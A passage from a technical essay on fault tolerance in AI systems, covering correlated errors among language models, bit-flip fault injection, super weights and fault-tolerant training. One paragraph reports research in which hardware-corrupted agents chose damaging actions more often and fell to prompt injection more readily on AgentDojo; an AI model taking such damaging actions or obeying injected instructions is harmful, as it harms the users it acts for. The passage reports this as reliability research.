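Cost was one reason N-version programming remained rare, and AI has made extra versions cheap. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the 200 acceptance tests.

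Over a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, but at least two failed together on 429 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, this would be expected on about 115. The most common fault was again geometrical. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points are almost in a straight line, that circle is enormous, although a much smaller one can contain them. Programs written by different agents in different languages had this fault.

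Ron and colleagues also tried every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 per program to 131 per group, which they called the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful for coding agents. However, much of the improvement comes from outvoting a single bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs and accounts for more than half of all failures. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures, not much more than the groups' 131. Voting did little against the shared geometrical fault, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

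*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of tasks, with twelve models solving 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. For each group of programs, the paper reports the reliability that voting added as a fraction of what it would have added if failures were independent. The fraction was 0.43 for groups of three and 0.44 for groups of five, so voting delivered less than half of the theoretical benefit. When one model wrote all the programs in a group, the fractions were only 0.27 and 0.24.

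Using different models helped much more than using different programming languages, and rewording the instructions made almost no difference, even when the prompt asked for an unconventional solution. The programs also failed together more often on extreme inputs, such as the largest size the problem allowed. These are the inputs programmers most often get wrong and where a backup would be most useful.

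### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at answers to questions instead of programs. They used three sets of data:

- 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models
- 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on Helm, a leaderboard at Stanford
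- 20 models' ratings of 1,800 pairings of a CV with a job description

On Helm, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so models that picked among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, which mostly had ten options, models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance.

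Two models were more likely to agree on a wrong answer if they came from the same company, shared a basic design or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they had different makers and designs. Two Helm models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

Random choice is a low baseline, since a good exam question has a tempting wrong option that also attracts many people. The 60% figure applies only to questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't give the chance that a vote will fail. But it shows that a second model often can't catch the first one's mistake. Kim and colleagues found the same problem when they used one model's answers to mark another's. The marker accepted wrong answers that matched its own, so it overrated weaker models, especially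 those from the same company. Von Neumann's imperfect checkers worked because their errors were independent of the errors they checked, and a model that marks a closely related model doesn't meet that condition.

Nogueira and colleagues' results seem to contradict one of these findings, because the stronger models in their experiment had failures less like those of other models. The contrast may arise because writing code differs from answering multiple-choice questions, but part of it could come from their measure, which scores how far the overlap between two programs' failures exceeds chance. On ten tests, two programs that fail exactly the same tests score 3. If one program fails a single test and the other fails five, including that one, the score is only 1, even though the better program never fails alone. A strong model paired with a weak one will therefore tend to look independent.

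Later work on particular tasks mostly supports the pessimistic view. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. Weak voters can make a majority less accurate than its best member even without shared errors, so this comparison alone is weak evidence of them. But if 15 models were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right 98% of the time.

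*SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges of whether answers are correct. The best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points better than the best judge alone, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes.

Statisticians express this kind of overlap as an effective number of votes. If *n* voters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

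*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Hidden Clones* (2026) uses this formula to show that a large family of closely related models can count as little more than one vote, although a simple majority gives every member a full one. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates, and the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.591. By the formula, 30 such models are worth about 1.65 independent ones. The study suggests several causes, including similar training text and the nature of the questions. Some of the official answers also looked wrong, but removing the suspect questions made little difference.

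### Asking one model many times

A language model normally picks each word partly by chance, so it can give different answers to the same question. In a method called self-consistency, users ask a single model the same question several times and take the most common answer. Whether this works depends on what kind of mistakes the model makes.

Repeating a task and taking the majority answer helps a system that fails at random, but not one that always fails the same tasks. If each succeeds on 80% of its attempts, a majority of three attempts raises the first system's success rate to about 90%, and a majority of 15 raises it to 99.6%. The second system repeats the same wrong answer on every task it fails, so its success rate remains 80%.

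Voting can even reduce accuracy. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model picks the right one 30% of the time. A majority of three attempts is right about 22% of the time, and a majority of 15 only 5%. Voting favors the model's most likely answer, so it helps only if that answer is correct.

The study of numerical estimates separated the two kinds of mistake. The errors of two attempts by the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so by the formula 30 attempts are worth only 1.1 independent ones. But the correlation nearly disappeared when the researchers measured each attempt against that model's average answer to the question. The attempts scattered independently around a wrong value, so averaging more of them brings the result closer to that wrong value.

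For the same reason, a unanimous result is weaker evidence than it looks. It shows that the model answers that question consistently, but a model that has firmly learned a misconception will also answer it consistently.

### Measuring joint failures

Engineers need to measure how often redundant systems fail together, because they cannot infer it from the number of copies or the variety of makers. They can do this by running every candidate system on a sample of cases from the actual job, with checked answers, and recording which systems fail on which cases. They can then use that record to calculate the error rate of a vote among any combination of the systems, without assuming that they fail independently. The sample has to come from the actual job because models that rarely fail together on contest problems may still make the same mistakes about Colombian law.

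*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) supports this approach. It fitted a statistical model to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks, and the fitted model predicted how serious the panel's mistakes would be on cases not used in the fitting. The fitted model could also be used to choose how many votes to require for acceptance when wrongly accepting a bad case is worse than wrongly rejecting a good one. The method allows for shared errors being more common among bad cases than good ones, as would happen if reviewers made independent errors on sound code but all missed the same bug.

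For very demanding jobs, no practical sample is big enough. If two systems never fail together in 1,000 cases, their true rate of joint failure could still be as high as 0.3%. That may be acceptable for sorting letters, but American aviation regulators in effect allow a critical system no more than one failure in a billion hours. At that rate, a single system would run for more than 100,000 years on average before failing once. Butler and Finelli's NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that experiments can't justify assuming independence at that level, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to replace experiments.

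The sample also has to include the conditions the system will meet. Ariane's guidance software had worked well on Ariane 4, and tests based on those flights would have found no joint failures, however many were run. Nobody had tested the units with Ariane 5's planned trajectory. The inquiry found that engineers could have done so on the ground, with simulated signals and a turntable, and that the test would have exposed the fault.

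## Whether trained neural networks survive damage

If Lanier's remark that software "breaks before it bends" also holds for trained networks, corrupting a few weights should ruin a network. The researchers who revived neural networks in the 1980s argued instead that a network spreads what it has learned over many weights, so losing a few would make its answers slightly worse without completely erasing anything. They often cited this graceful degradation as an advantage over conventional programs. But their networks were tiny by today's standards, and a language model with billions of weights might behave differently.

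Researchers now test this by fault injection, deliberately corrupting part of a system and measuring what happens. Most of the recent experiments flip bits, as a stray particle might. The harm from a flip depends heavily on which bit of a number it hits.

### What one flipped bit does to a weight

One common format, float16, stores each number in 16 bits and works like scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, five give an exponent *E* between 0 and 31, and ten give a fraction *F* between 0 and 1,023. Except at the lowest and highest exponents, which have special meanings, the number is

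± 2ᴱ⁻¹⁵ × (1 + *F*/1024)

Suppose a weight is 0.1875, which is 2⁻³ × 1.5. Its exponent is 12, or 01100 in binary, and its fraction is 512, or 1000000000. A single flip can turn it into any of 16 other numbers, including these:

| Bit that flips | New value of the weight |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.1876 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.125 |
| Sign bit | −0.1875 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 0.0007 |
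| Highest exponent bit | 12,288 |

The last flip multiplies the weight by 65,536, while no other flip more than quadruples it. The highest exponent bit is 0 in every number smaller than 2, and nearly all trained weights are much smaller than that, so flipping that bit almost always makes a weight enormous.

A unit in a large network adds up thousands of weighted inputs, so a slightly wrong weight barely changes the sum, and a weight that drops to almost zero removes only one input. But a weight of 12,288 can make one input dominate the sum. The damage can then spread, because most language models rescale the numbers that pass between layers to keep their typical size near 1. Suppose there are 3,072 of these numbers, each about 1 in size, and one changes to 12,288. Rescaling divides them all by their root mean square, now about 222. The other 3,071 numbers shrink to about 0.005, so the next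 layer receives little except the error.

### Random flips in three language models

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped one bit at a time in models from Microsoft, DeepSeek and Google with 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights. They used 13 sets of tasks in reasoning, other languages, mathematics and programming, and injected ten faults at random places for each question. Each flip corrupted either a stored weight or a number the model had just calculated.

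Averaged over the three models, scores fell by no more than about five percentage points on any set of tasks. The largest drop on multiple-choice questions was from 83.7% to 79.5%, on a set of yes-or-no questions called BoolQ. The largest drop on tasks that required longer answers was from 42.4% to 37.4%, on a set of programming problems.

These averages combine flips that do very different amounts of harm. The Microsoft model, Phi, scored 84.0% on BoolQ without faults. When Huang and colleagues flipped the highest exponent bit of a calculated number while the model was reading the question, it scored 62.8%, where guessing would score about 50%. With a flip at any other position, it scored at least 80.5%. A random flip hits the highest exponent bit one time in 16. If flips at the other 15 positions did no harm, the average loss would be (84.0 − 62.8) ÷ 16, or about 1.3 points. Huang and colleagues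 measured the same loss for random flips at this stage, so the small average comes from many nearly harmless flips and a few very harmful ones.

The number format matters for the same reason. Huang and colleagues found that models recovered best when their weights were stored in whole-number formats, followed by float16, float32 and finally bfloat16. A whole-number format has no exponent, so a flip can't push a number outside a limited range. Bfloat16 uses eight bits for the exponent, and flipping the highest one multiplies a small weight by 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Float32 also has an eight-bit exponent, but it has 32 bits in total instead of 16, so a random flip is half as likely to hit the exponent.

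The harm also depends on when a fault occurs. A language model first reads the whole prompt and stores intermediate results. It then produces one token (a word or part of a word) and feeds it back in to produce the next. On multiple-choice questions, the first token usually determines the answer, so a miscalculation while producing it did the most harm and later ones did almost none. In longer answers, a corrupted weight did more harm than a single miscalculation because the model uses the weight again for every token. When faults occurred while the models were reading the programming problems, accuracy fell to 40.2% after a miscalculation and to 38.2% with a corrupted weight.

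Some steps in a long answer were also much more sensitive to faults than others. For one mathematics problem, Huang and colleagues injected 100 faults at every fourth step. Most steps tolerated nearly all of them, but at two steps accuracy fell by up to 10%. They suspect these steps produced something the later reasoning relied on, such as a number in the calculation.

### Later layers that correct earlier ones

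In these experiments, the layers of a network mostly reduced small disturbances, though they could in principle magnify them. Phi, which has 32 layers, scored between 81.3% and 82.2% on a set of reasoning questions when a flip struck one of the first 29, and between 80.2% and 80.4% when it struck one of the last three. The difference is small, but the other two models showed the same pattern.

Huang and colleagues concluded that later layers partly correct the errors of earlier ones. One reason is that each layer in these models adds its result to a running total instead of replacing the total, so a bad result leaves much of the earlier calculation intact. Errors in the last layers do more harm because few or no layers follow to correct them. Von Neumann had found the same problem with the last organ in his networks.

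Within a layer, the most sensitive step was the one that compresses a long list of numbers into a shorter one. Flips at this step in the last layer lowered the three models' BoolQ scores by 7 to 10 points. Flips at the step that expands the list did the least harm. Huang and colleagues think that expansion spreads an error over many numbers, while compression concentrates it.

They also tested a larger Microsoft model with a mixture-of-experts design, in which a small component, the router, sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, or experts. Corrupted weights did less harm than in Phi because only 20–30% of the experts were active during the tests, and a fault in an idle expert changes nothing. A single fault in the router can send tokens to the wrong experts and severely reduce performance, but the router contains less than 0.1% of the weights, so a random fault will seldom hit it.

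### Faults in the chip that runs the network

Flipping bits only in weights and calculated values leaves out much of what a computer does. For example, the graphics processors (GPUs) that run most language models also have to work out where in memory to find each number. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore injected faults into the individual instructions a GPU carries out. They tested six small models, with between 124 million and 3.2 billion weights, running each 4,000 times with one to eight faults.

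With one fault, an average of 21.7% of runs crashed or produced different text. With eight faults, 85.6% did. If each fault independently has a 21.7% chance of spoiling a run, eight faults should spoil 1 − 0.783⁸, or 85.9%, so the result closely matches Dijkstra's arithmetic. This match also means there was no sudden collapse after a certain number of faults.

But most of the harm came from crashes, not from wrong numbers in the network. When Chai and colleagues flipped the lower bits of 32-bit values, an average of about 17% of runs crashed, while less than 1% finished with different text. They traced over 90% of the crashes to a handful of causes, mostly attempts to use an illegal memory address. Unlike a slightly wrong weight, which is still nearly right, a slightly wrong address may point to a different number or to nothing. This is the brittleness that Lanier described, and it comes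 from the conventional program under the network.

The remaining faults caused silent data corruption, in which hardware returns a wrong result without reporting an error. Chai and colleagues examined 200 of these cases. Wrong numbers caused 89% of them and wrong addresses 11%. In one case, a single bit flip turned a value of about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷, as happens when the highest exponent bit of a float32 number changes. In two of the three model families, flips of that bit silently changed the output text in almost a quarter of runs.

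The last step, which turns the network's internal numbers into probabilities for the next token, was the most vulnerable part of all six models. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that errors near the end do more harm. But in Llama3.2-3B, faults in the first layer were by far the most damaging and changed the output almost 30% of the time. A layer can therefore be critical without being near the end, so engineers would have to measure each model separately.

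Chai and colleagues counted any change in the text as corruption, even if the new wording was just as good. Because their method is extremely slow, they tested each kind of task on only one question or passage. Their comparison between tasks is therefore weak evidence, although the pattern of crashes appears in all six models.

### Agents that run on a corrupted weight

An agent can sometimes see the results of its mistakes and try again. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (Rubey, Coalson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps when the fault is in the model itself. The researchers recorded 6,814 runs on 218 tasks, more than 4,300 of them with a fault. In each faulty run, they flipped two bits of one randomly chosen weight and left it corrupted throughout. The three models had 27 or 30 billion weights.

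They flipped two bits because the error-correcting codes in modern GPUs repair single flips. A code with Hamming's extra digit would at least detect a double flip, so the experiment shows what happens if a corrupted weight is used anyway. In Huang and colleagues' tests of Phi, the second flip lowered the model's average score only slightly further. Phi averaged 65.5% over all 13 sets of tasks without faults, 64.0% with one flip in a weight and 61.9% with two.

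Rubey and colleagues found a similarly modest effect on a benchmark of instructions for smart homes, where the accuracy of their main model, Qwen3.6-27B, fell from 75.6% to 71.4%. Its average output rose by 51.3%, from 1,656 to 2,505 tokens per run, but a typical run grew by less. Across all three benchmarks, 96% of the extra text came from what they call token storms, in which a model repeats one token until it reaches the length limit.

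A second benchmark, AgentDojo, let the agents act over several turns. Corrupted weights sometimes caused an agent to call a tool in the wrong format. The two Qwen models recovered from about a quarter of these malformed calls, and the third model, Granite4.1-30B, recovered from 3.3%. Some agents noticed that the intended change had not happened and issued a corrected call. Others compared the call with the tool's specification and found the mismatch. No agent recovered from a token storm, partly because AgentDojo ends a run when a turn contains no valid action.

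The agents' completion rate on AgentDojo tasks fell by about four percentage points for two of the models and rose from 51% to 57% for Qwen3.8-27B. A random fault is unlikely to have improved that model, so differences of this size may be chance. Rubey and colleagues call for more rigorous statistics to separate the effects of faults from ordinary variation between runs.

After some faults, the agent still wrote fluently, but its actions were wrong despite being valid in form. One agent misread a number, another changed a transaction without good reason, and a third reported a problem to the wrong recipient. Beardow worried about this kind of failure in 2010. A program can easily detect a token storm or a crash, but catching a sensible-looking payment of the wrong amount requires checking the payment itself.

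The effect of a fault on harmful behaviour differed between models. In a set of scenarios where an agent can choose a damaging action, Qwen3.6-27B did so in 33.3% of runs without a fault and 42.2% with one. The other two models both started at 5.6% and fell slightly, to 3.4% and 4.5%. All the fault-free rates are multiples of one eighteenth, so they may come from as few as 18 runs per model. If so, even the nine-point rise could easily be chance.

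AgentDojo also tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Random faults changed the attackers' average success rate by less than two percentage points. But Rubey and colleagues also took one fault that had led to a successful attack and ran the corrupted model on every AgentDojo task. Attacks succeeded 43% of the time instead of 31%, and 92% instead of 57% in tasks involving the messaging program Slack. The model completed as many ordinary tasks as before, so a test of its usefulness would not have revealed the fault. They picked this fault because it had already done harm, so the result shows that such faults exist but not how common they are.

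### Weights that a model cannot lose

All these faults were random. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead searched for the weights that matter most. They found that setting a single weight in Llama-7B to zero cut the model's average score on seven tests from 70.1% to 35.1% and made it write gibberish. When they kept that weight and set 7,000 other unusually large weights to zero, the average fell only to 69.2%.

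They also measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 6 is equivalent to guessing the next token from six equally likely ones. Removing Llama-7B's super weight raised its perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles from 5.7 to 1,211.

The weight is in an early layer, at the same kind of compressing step that Huang and colleagues found most sensitive. It multiplies an already large number into an enormous one. Because each layer adds to a running total, this number stays the same size through the rest of the network, whatever the prompt. The running total helps a network tolerate errors in one layer, but it also makes all the later layers depend on this one early number.

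One effect of the super weight is to make common words such as "the" less likely. After the words "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%. When Yu and colleagues put the enormous number back but left the weight at zero, only about 42% of the lost accuracy returned, so the weight must also work in some other way.

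Most of the models Yu and colleagues examined had no more than three super weights, and none had more than six. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the experiment on five models, using the positions Yu and colleagues had published. Perplexity rose sharply in all five. Removing one weight from Mistral-7B reduced its accuracy on science questions from 80.3% to 25.6%, about what guessing would achieve. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold, but its accuracy on the same questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%.

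That last result is also a reason for caution about the other experiments. A multiple-choice test usually checks only which listed answer the model gives the highest probability. The right answer can still rank first even if the model can no longer write a sentence. Most of Huang and colleagues' tasks were multiple-choice, so their averages may understate how much damage impairs writing.

Subramanian and colleagues found no effect in five other models, including Gemma-2-9B and several newer versions of Llama. They had no published super weight positions for these models, so they removed the two largest weights in the relevant layers. But a super weight need not be the largest weight, and is better identified by the unusually large numbers it produces, so the test may have missed super weights in these models.

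They also trained OLMo-1B while letting only some of its weights change. Accuracy fell from 60.7% to 26.3% when they trained only the 4,096 weights they had ranked as most important, but rose to 64.2% when they trained the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer. They ran the random version only once, but the difference is large. It suggests that a model can be sensitive to changes in its critical weights as well as to their loss.

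Models can be fragile at the level of units as well as single weights. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports the most extreme case, in which disabling three chosen units out of more than a billion made a model with 72 billion weights collapse. In the same study, performance fell in sharp steps instead of gradually as researchers disabled critical units. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports that disabling five units was enough to ruin one model that handles both images and text, while ruining another took at least 1,200.

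A mixture-of-experts model divides its work among many experts, but it can still depend heavily on a few of them. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing three ordinary experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B raised its perplexity only from 8.70 to 8.71, while removing a few "super experts" made it repeat itself and lose its ability to reason. In a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) looked for single critical weights in four mixture-of-experts models. Only a Qwen3 model stopped writing coherently when he removed the candidate weights, which in that model were in the same super experts.

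Wesel suggested that most of these models avoid super weights because their training penalises sending too much work to any one expert. Qwen3's training applies this penalty more loosely, so its experts can specialise more. He could not afford the training runs needed to test this explanation, and his method may have missed critical weights in the other three models. If he is right, fragility depends partly on choices developers make during training.

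### Removing large parts of a network

A corrupted weight puts a wrong value into the calculation, while a deleted one only leaves a value out. Networks can tolerate a surprising amount of deletion if the parts to delete are chosen carefully. Developers use this technique, called pruning, to make models smaller and faster.

*PIP* (2025) reports that perplexity rose as researchers pruned more of several OPT models. The paper gives the amount pruned as percentages, which correspond to whole layers, for example three, five and seven of the smallest model's 24.

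| Model | Intact | About 12% removed | About 21% removed | About 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 16.9 | 20.4 | 38.7 | 98.9 |
| OPT-2.7B | 15.2 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 44.6 |
| OPT-6.7B | 13.2 | 15.6 | 19.8 | 35.3 |

This is close to graceful degradation. Performance declines from the first cut, then declines faster, but no single step destroys the model. Larger models tolerate the same proportional loss better, probably partly because they have more parts they can do without.

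Removing individual weights can produce a different performance curve. Subramanian and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Jaiswal and colleagues, who found that language models can tolerate losing 30–50% of their weights without retraining if the smallest ones are removed. Beyond a certain threshold, performance collapses.

A network can survive more damage if it is trained again afterward. In *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024), researchers cut down language models and then trained them to turn texts into lists of numbers that a search program can compare. Removing 30–50% of a model did little harm, but performance fell sharply once a model had fewer than about a billion weights. Producing these lists is easier than writing, so a chatbot might not survive the same cuts as well.

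Retraining may even make up for a missing super weight. *Superweight Surgery*, a forum post, describes deleting one from OLMo-1B and training a very small patch in its place. The patch restored about 93% of the lost performance by spreading the work over other connections instead of relearning the original value. This is one person's experiment on one small model. If the result holds up, some weights are critical only because of how training happened to go, and a network could do the same job without depending on a single weight.

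### How likely a fault is to hit a critical point

Random faults usually do little harm, even though losing one particular weight can be fatal, because such weights are rare. A random fault in Llama-7B has about a one in seven billion chance of hitting its super weight, so an experiment with a few thousand random faults will almost certainly miss it. The highest exponent bit is much easier to hit because every weight has one. In a 16-bit format, a random flip lands there one time in 16, and a random pair of flips includes it one time in eight, so the main danger from random hardware faults is that an ordinary weight becomes enormous. An adversary can do far more harm than random faults by targeting the few points that matter.

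Lanier's description therefore only partly fits trained networks. They tolerate most random faults and the gradual removal of large, well-chosen parts, but damage at a few critical points breaks them as abruptly as a hand-written program. Similarly, a person can live with one hemisphere of the brain but die from a small stroke in the brainstem.

This makes average accuracy a poor guide to risk. A model that loses four points on average may work normally in most runs and fail completely in a few, and someone who relies on it needs to know how often complete failures occur and whether anything will detect them. But the same fact also means that protection requires less duplication than von Neumann's calculations would suggest. Yu and colleagues could find a super weight by running a model on a single prompt, and the most dangerous bit is in the same position in every number, so engineers can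 concentrate on protecting those weights and bits instead of copying the whole network.

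## Methods that help neural networks tolerate faults

Wood wrote in 2010 that AI algorithms could include "aspects of fault tolerance", but he did not name any. Developers can now train a network to work with faulty parts, limit how much a fault can change a number, or check the network's arithmetic and correct the errors. None of these methods needs anything like von Neumann's thousands of copies, but each misses some kinds of fault.

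### Training with parts missing

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues invented dropout to stop networks from memorising their training examples, not to protect them from broken hardware. At each training step, the program picks a new random set of units, say 20% of them, and sets their outputs to zero. It divides the remaining outputs by 0.8, which keeps the total about the same on average. After training, the network uses all its units.

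A small calculation shows why this spreads information out. Suppose a unit should output 6 and has six inputs, all equal to 1. It could have a weight of 6 on one input and 0 on the others, or a weight of 1 on each. Without dropout, both versions output exactly 6, so training has no reason to prefer either. With 20% dropout, the version that relies on one input outputs 7.5 four times in five and 0 the rest of the time, so its average squared error is 9. For the version with equal weights, it is only 1.5. In general, if *p* is the share of inputs dropped and *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on are the weights, then

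average squared error = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (*w*₁² + *w*₂² + …)

For a given total, the sum of the squared weights is smallest when the weights are equal, so training that reduces this sum moves them toward equality. If an input later fails, the output falls from 6 to 5, whereas a unit that relied on that input alone would output 0.

*Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation The NeuroComp Project* (2025) explains the same effect by counting sub-networks. A network with *n* units contains 2ⁿ sub-networks, one for each combination of units left on, and losing a unit leaves another sub-network that dropout has already trained. This slightly exaggerates how many are trained, because even 100 units give about 10³⁰ sub-networks and training can try only a tiny fraction of them. But the sub-networks share weights, so training one usually improves the others.

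Zahid, Gambardella and colleagues (2020), in *FAT*, measured how much tolerance this kind of training adds. They trained small networks to sort photographs into ten categories, then fixed each channel in turn at a constant value, as a broken circuit might, and recorded the worst result. A channel is a group of units that respond to the same pattern in different parts of a picture. They compared ordinary training with a form of dropout that removes whole channels, and with their own fault-aware training, which sets channels to any value a broken circuit might produce, not only zero.

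| Training method | Accuracy without a fault | Accuracy with the worst stuck channel |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.57% | 50.83% |
| Dropout of whole channels | 84.41% | 80.14% |
| Fault-aware | 85.07% | 81.26% |

The ordinary network did so badly because of a single layer. A stuck channel in any other layer never took its accuracy below 76%. That layer was a critical point, like the super weights in some language models, and training with faults largely removed this weakness. On ImageNet, a much harder image dataset, the worst stuck channel cut accuracy from 54.16% to 22.80% after ordinary training, but only from 54.19% to 49.92% after fault-aware training.

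The faults in training should resemble the ones the hardware will produce. When Zahid and colleagues fixed the same pixel in every channel instead, one network's accuracy fell from 88.50% to 82.48% if it had been trained with dropout, but only from 88.06% to 86.55% if it had been trained with stuck pixels. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit* (2019) also reports that networks tolerate dead units better if the dropout rate in training is close to the rate at which units later fail.

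Fault-aware training took no longer than ordinary training, although very high fault rates during training reduced accuracy when no faults were present. It can also reduce the hardware needed for redundancy. To keep one network's worst-case error at 13.84%, engineers would have to triplicate 278 channels after ordinary training, but only two after fault-aware training.

### Language models trained on faulty arithmetic

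Retraining a large language model takes far more computation than retraining a small image network. Developers can reduce this by training only low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a finished model. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) describes doing this with LLaMA 3.1 8B for analog chips, which represent each weight as a physical quantity that is slightly off. The researchers trained the adapters with 6.7% noise. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, the original model scored 78.91% without noise. The adapted model scored 75.34% with 4% noise and 67.71% with 6.7%. This is graceful degradation, but the scores don't show how much of it is due to the training.

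In *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026) trained thousands of language models from scratch, the largest with 930 million weights. They wanted to know whether AI could run on chips that save energy by using voltages too low for reliable arithmetic. Whenever a model multiplied matrices, their simulation removed each block of four numbers with a fixed probability of up to 20%. The faults changed with every passage of text, so a model couldn't learn to avoid particular broken parts.

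McCourt and colleagues then worked out what share of each model's capacity remained useful despite the faults. If a fault-trained model with 500 million weights predicts text as well as a fault-free model with 200 million, for example, its useful capacity is 40%. This share fell at first as the models grew, but above a certain size it began to rise again. If the models had tolerated faults only by keeping copies of everything, the share should have kept falling towards zero. The researchers therefore suspect that the models learned something more like an efficient error-correcting code, in which redundancy stays a fixed fraction of the whole. They have not yet identified such a code inside the models.

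On the same simulated hardware, models trained without faults made worse predictions as soon as any faults appeared, and at high fault rates, training them on more text sometimes made their predictions even worse. Models trained with faults lost almost no capacity until the fault rate exceeded the one in their training, but they needed more text to reach the same quality, and the extra amount grew with the fault rate.

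It is not yet known whether this would work for a commercial model. If faults raise the lowest loss that any model can reach, useful capacity could collapse at larger sizes. The experiments couldn't rule this out, because even the largest models tested were far from that limit. McCourt and colleagues estimate that a proper test would take about as much computing as training the largest Llama 3 model.

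They also simulated a fairly mild kind of fault. Their proposed chip detects wrong results and discards them, so a fault removes a few numbers from a sum but never adds an enormous one. They injected no faults into the step that produces the final probabilities, which was the most vulnerable part of the models Chai and colleagues tested.

### Keeping numbers within their normal range

The most dangerous random bit flips make a number very large, and a program can prevent much of the harm by reducing such numbers. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020) describes a method called Ranger that does this. The developer runs the network on ordinary data and records the normal range of its activations, which are the outputs of its units. During use, the program enforces the limits of that range, so it changes any number above the upper limit before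 passing it to the next layer.

In the earlier example, a single fault turned one of 3,072 numbers from about 1 into 12,288, and rescaling then shrank all the others to about 0.005. If the program had cut the bad number to 20 before rescaling, the others would have shrunk only to about 0.94. The bad number would still have been wrong, but the next layer would have received the others nearly unchanged.

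Developers must choose where to apply the limits and how tight to make them. Ranger applies them at the activation functions, the fixed functions that turn each unit's sum into its output, and at selected layers after them, because a fault between two activation functions can still spread. Tighter limits stop more errors but also cut off some legitimate numbers, which lowers accuracy. Llama-7B relies on the enormous number that its super weight produces, so a limit that removed it would cause the kind of damage that clipping is meant to prevent. No limit can stop a wrong number that falls within the normal range, such as a weight with its sign reversed.

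### What memory correction leaves uncorrected

Memory codes repair the stored bits. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) reports that modern GPUs store 16 check bits with every 256 bits of data, an overhead of 6.25%. Manufacturers often use a code that corrects any single wrong bit and detects any two, as Hamming's code does with its extra digit.

The memory can't reliably handle larger errors, such as when one worn-out circuit in a memory chip corrupts 32 bits at once. The 16 checks can produce 65,536 patterns of results, and 272 of these indicate a single wrong bit (one for each of the 256 data bits and 16 check bits). If many bits change at random, the chance of getting one of those patterns is 272 ÷ 65,536, or about 0.4%. When that happens, the memory changes only the indicated bit and reports success, leaving other errors in place. The rest of the time it almost always detects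 the error but can't repair it, so the software has to reload the data or restart the job. Such errors are common enough in large clusters of chips to interrupt training runs.

RangeGuard uses the same 16 check bits to repair much larger errors, but only approximately. It assigns each 32-bit number in a block of eight to one of 16 ranges and calculates the check bits from the eight range labels instead of the data. When the chip reads the block, it works out the labels again and uses the check bits to correct up to two wrong labels. It then replaces each number whose label was wrong with a typical value from the correct range.

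In a simplified version with four ranges, all numbers between -2 and 2 share a label and have a typical value of 0.5. If a bit flip makes a weight of 0.1875 extremely large, RangeGuard replaces it with 0.5. The weight is still wrong, but a network can usually tolerate an error of that size. RangeGuard can replace two completely corrupted numbers, so it can handle up to 64 wrong bits in a block.

Ko and colleagues simulated random bit flips in the weights and activations of Llama-3.2-1B. Without protection, some runs collapsed when one bit in ten billion was wrong. With RangeGuard, the model kept working well when one bit in a million was wrong, and lost a little accuracy at one in 100,000. The method needs a new memory controller, which must also keep an exact error-correcting code for data that can't be approximated, such as program instructions.

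### Checking a multiplication

Engineers can protect calculations as well as stored numbers with algorithm-based fault tolerance, which adds checksums to the matrices that a chip multiplies. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying matrices accounts for nearly all the arithmetic in a large language model. The chip computes each entry in the answer by multiplying the numbers in the same row of the first matrix by the matching numbers in the same column of the second, then adding the products.

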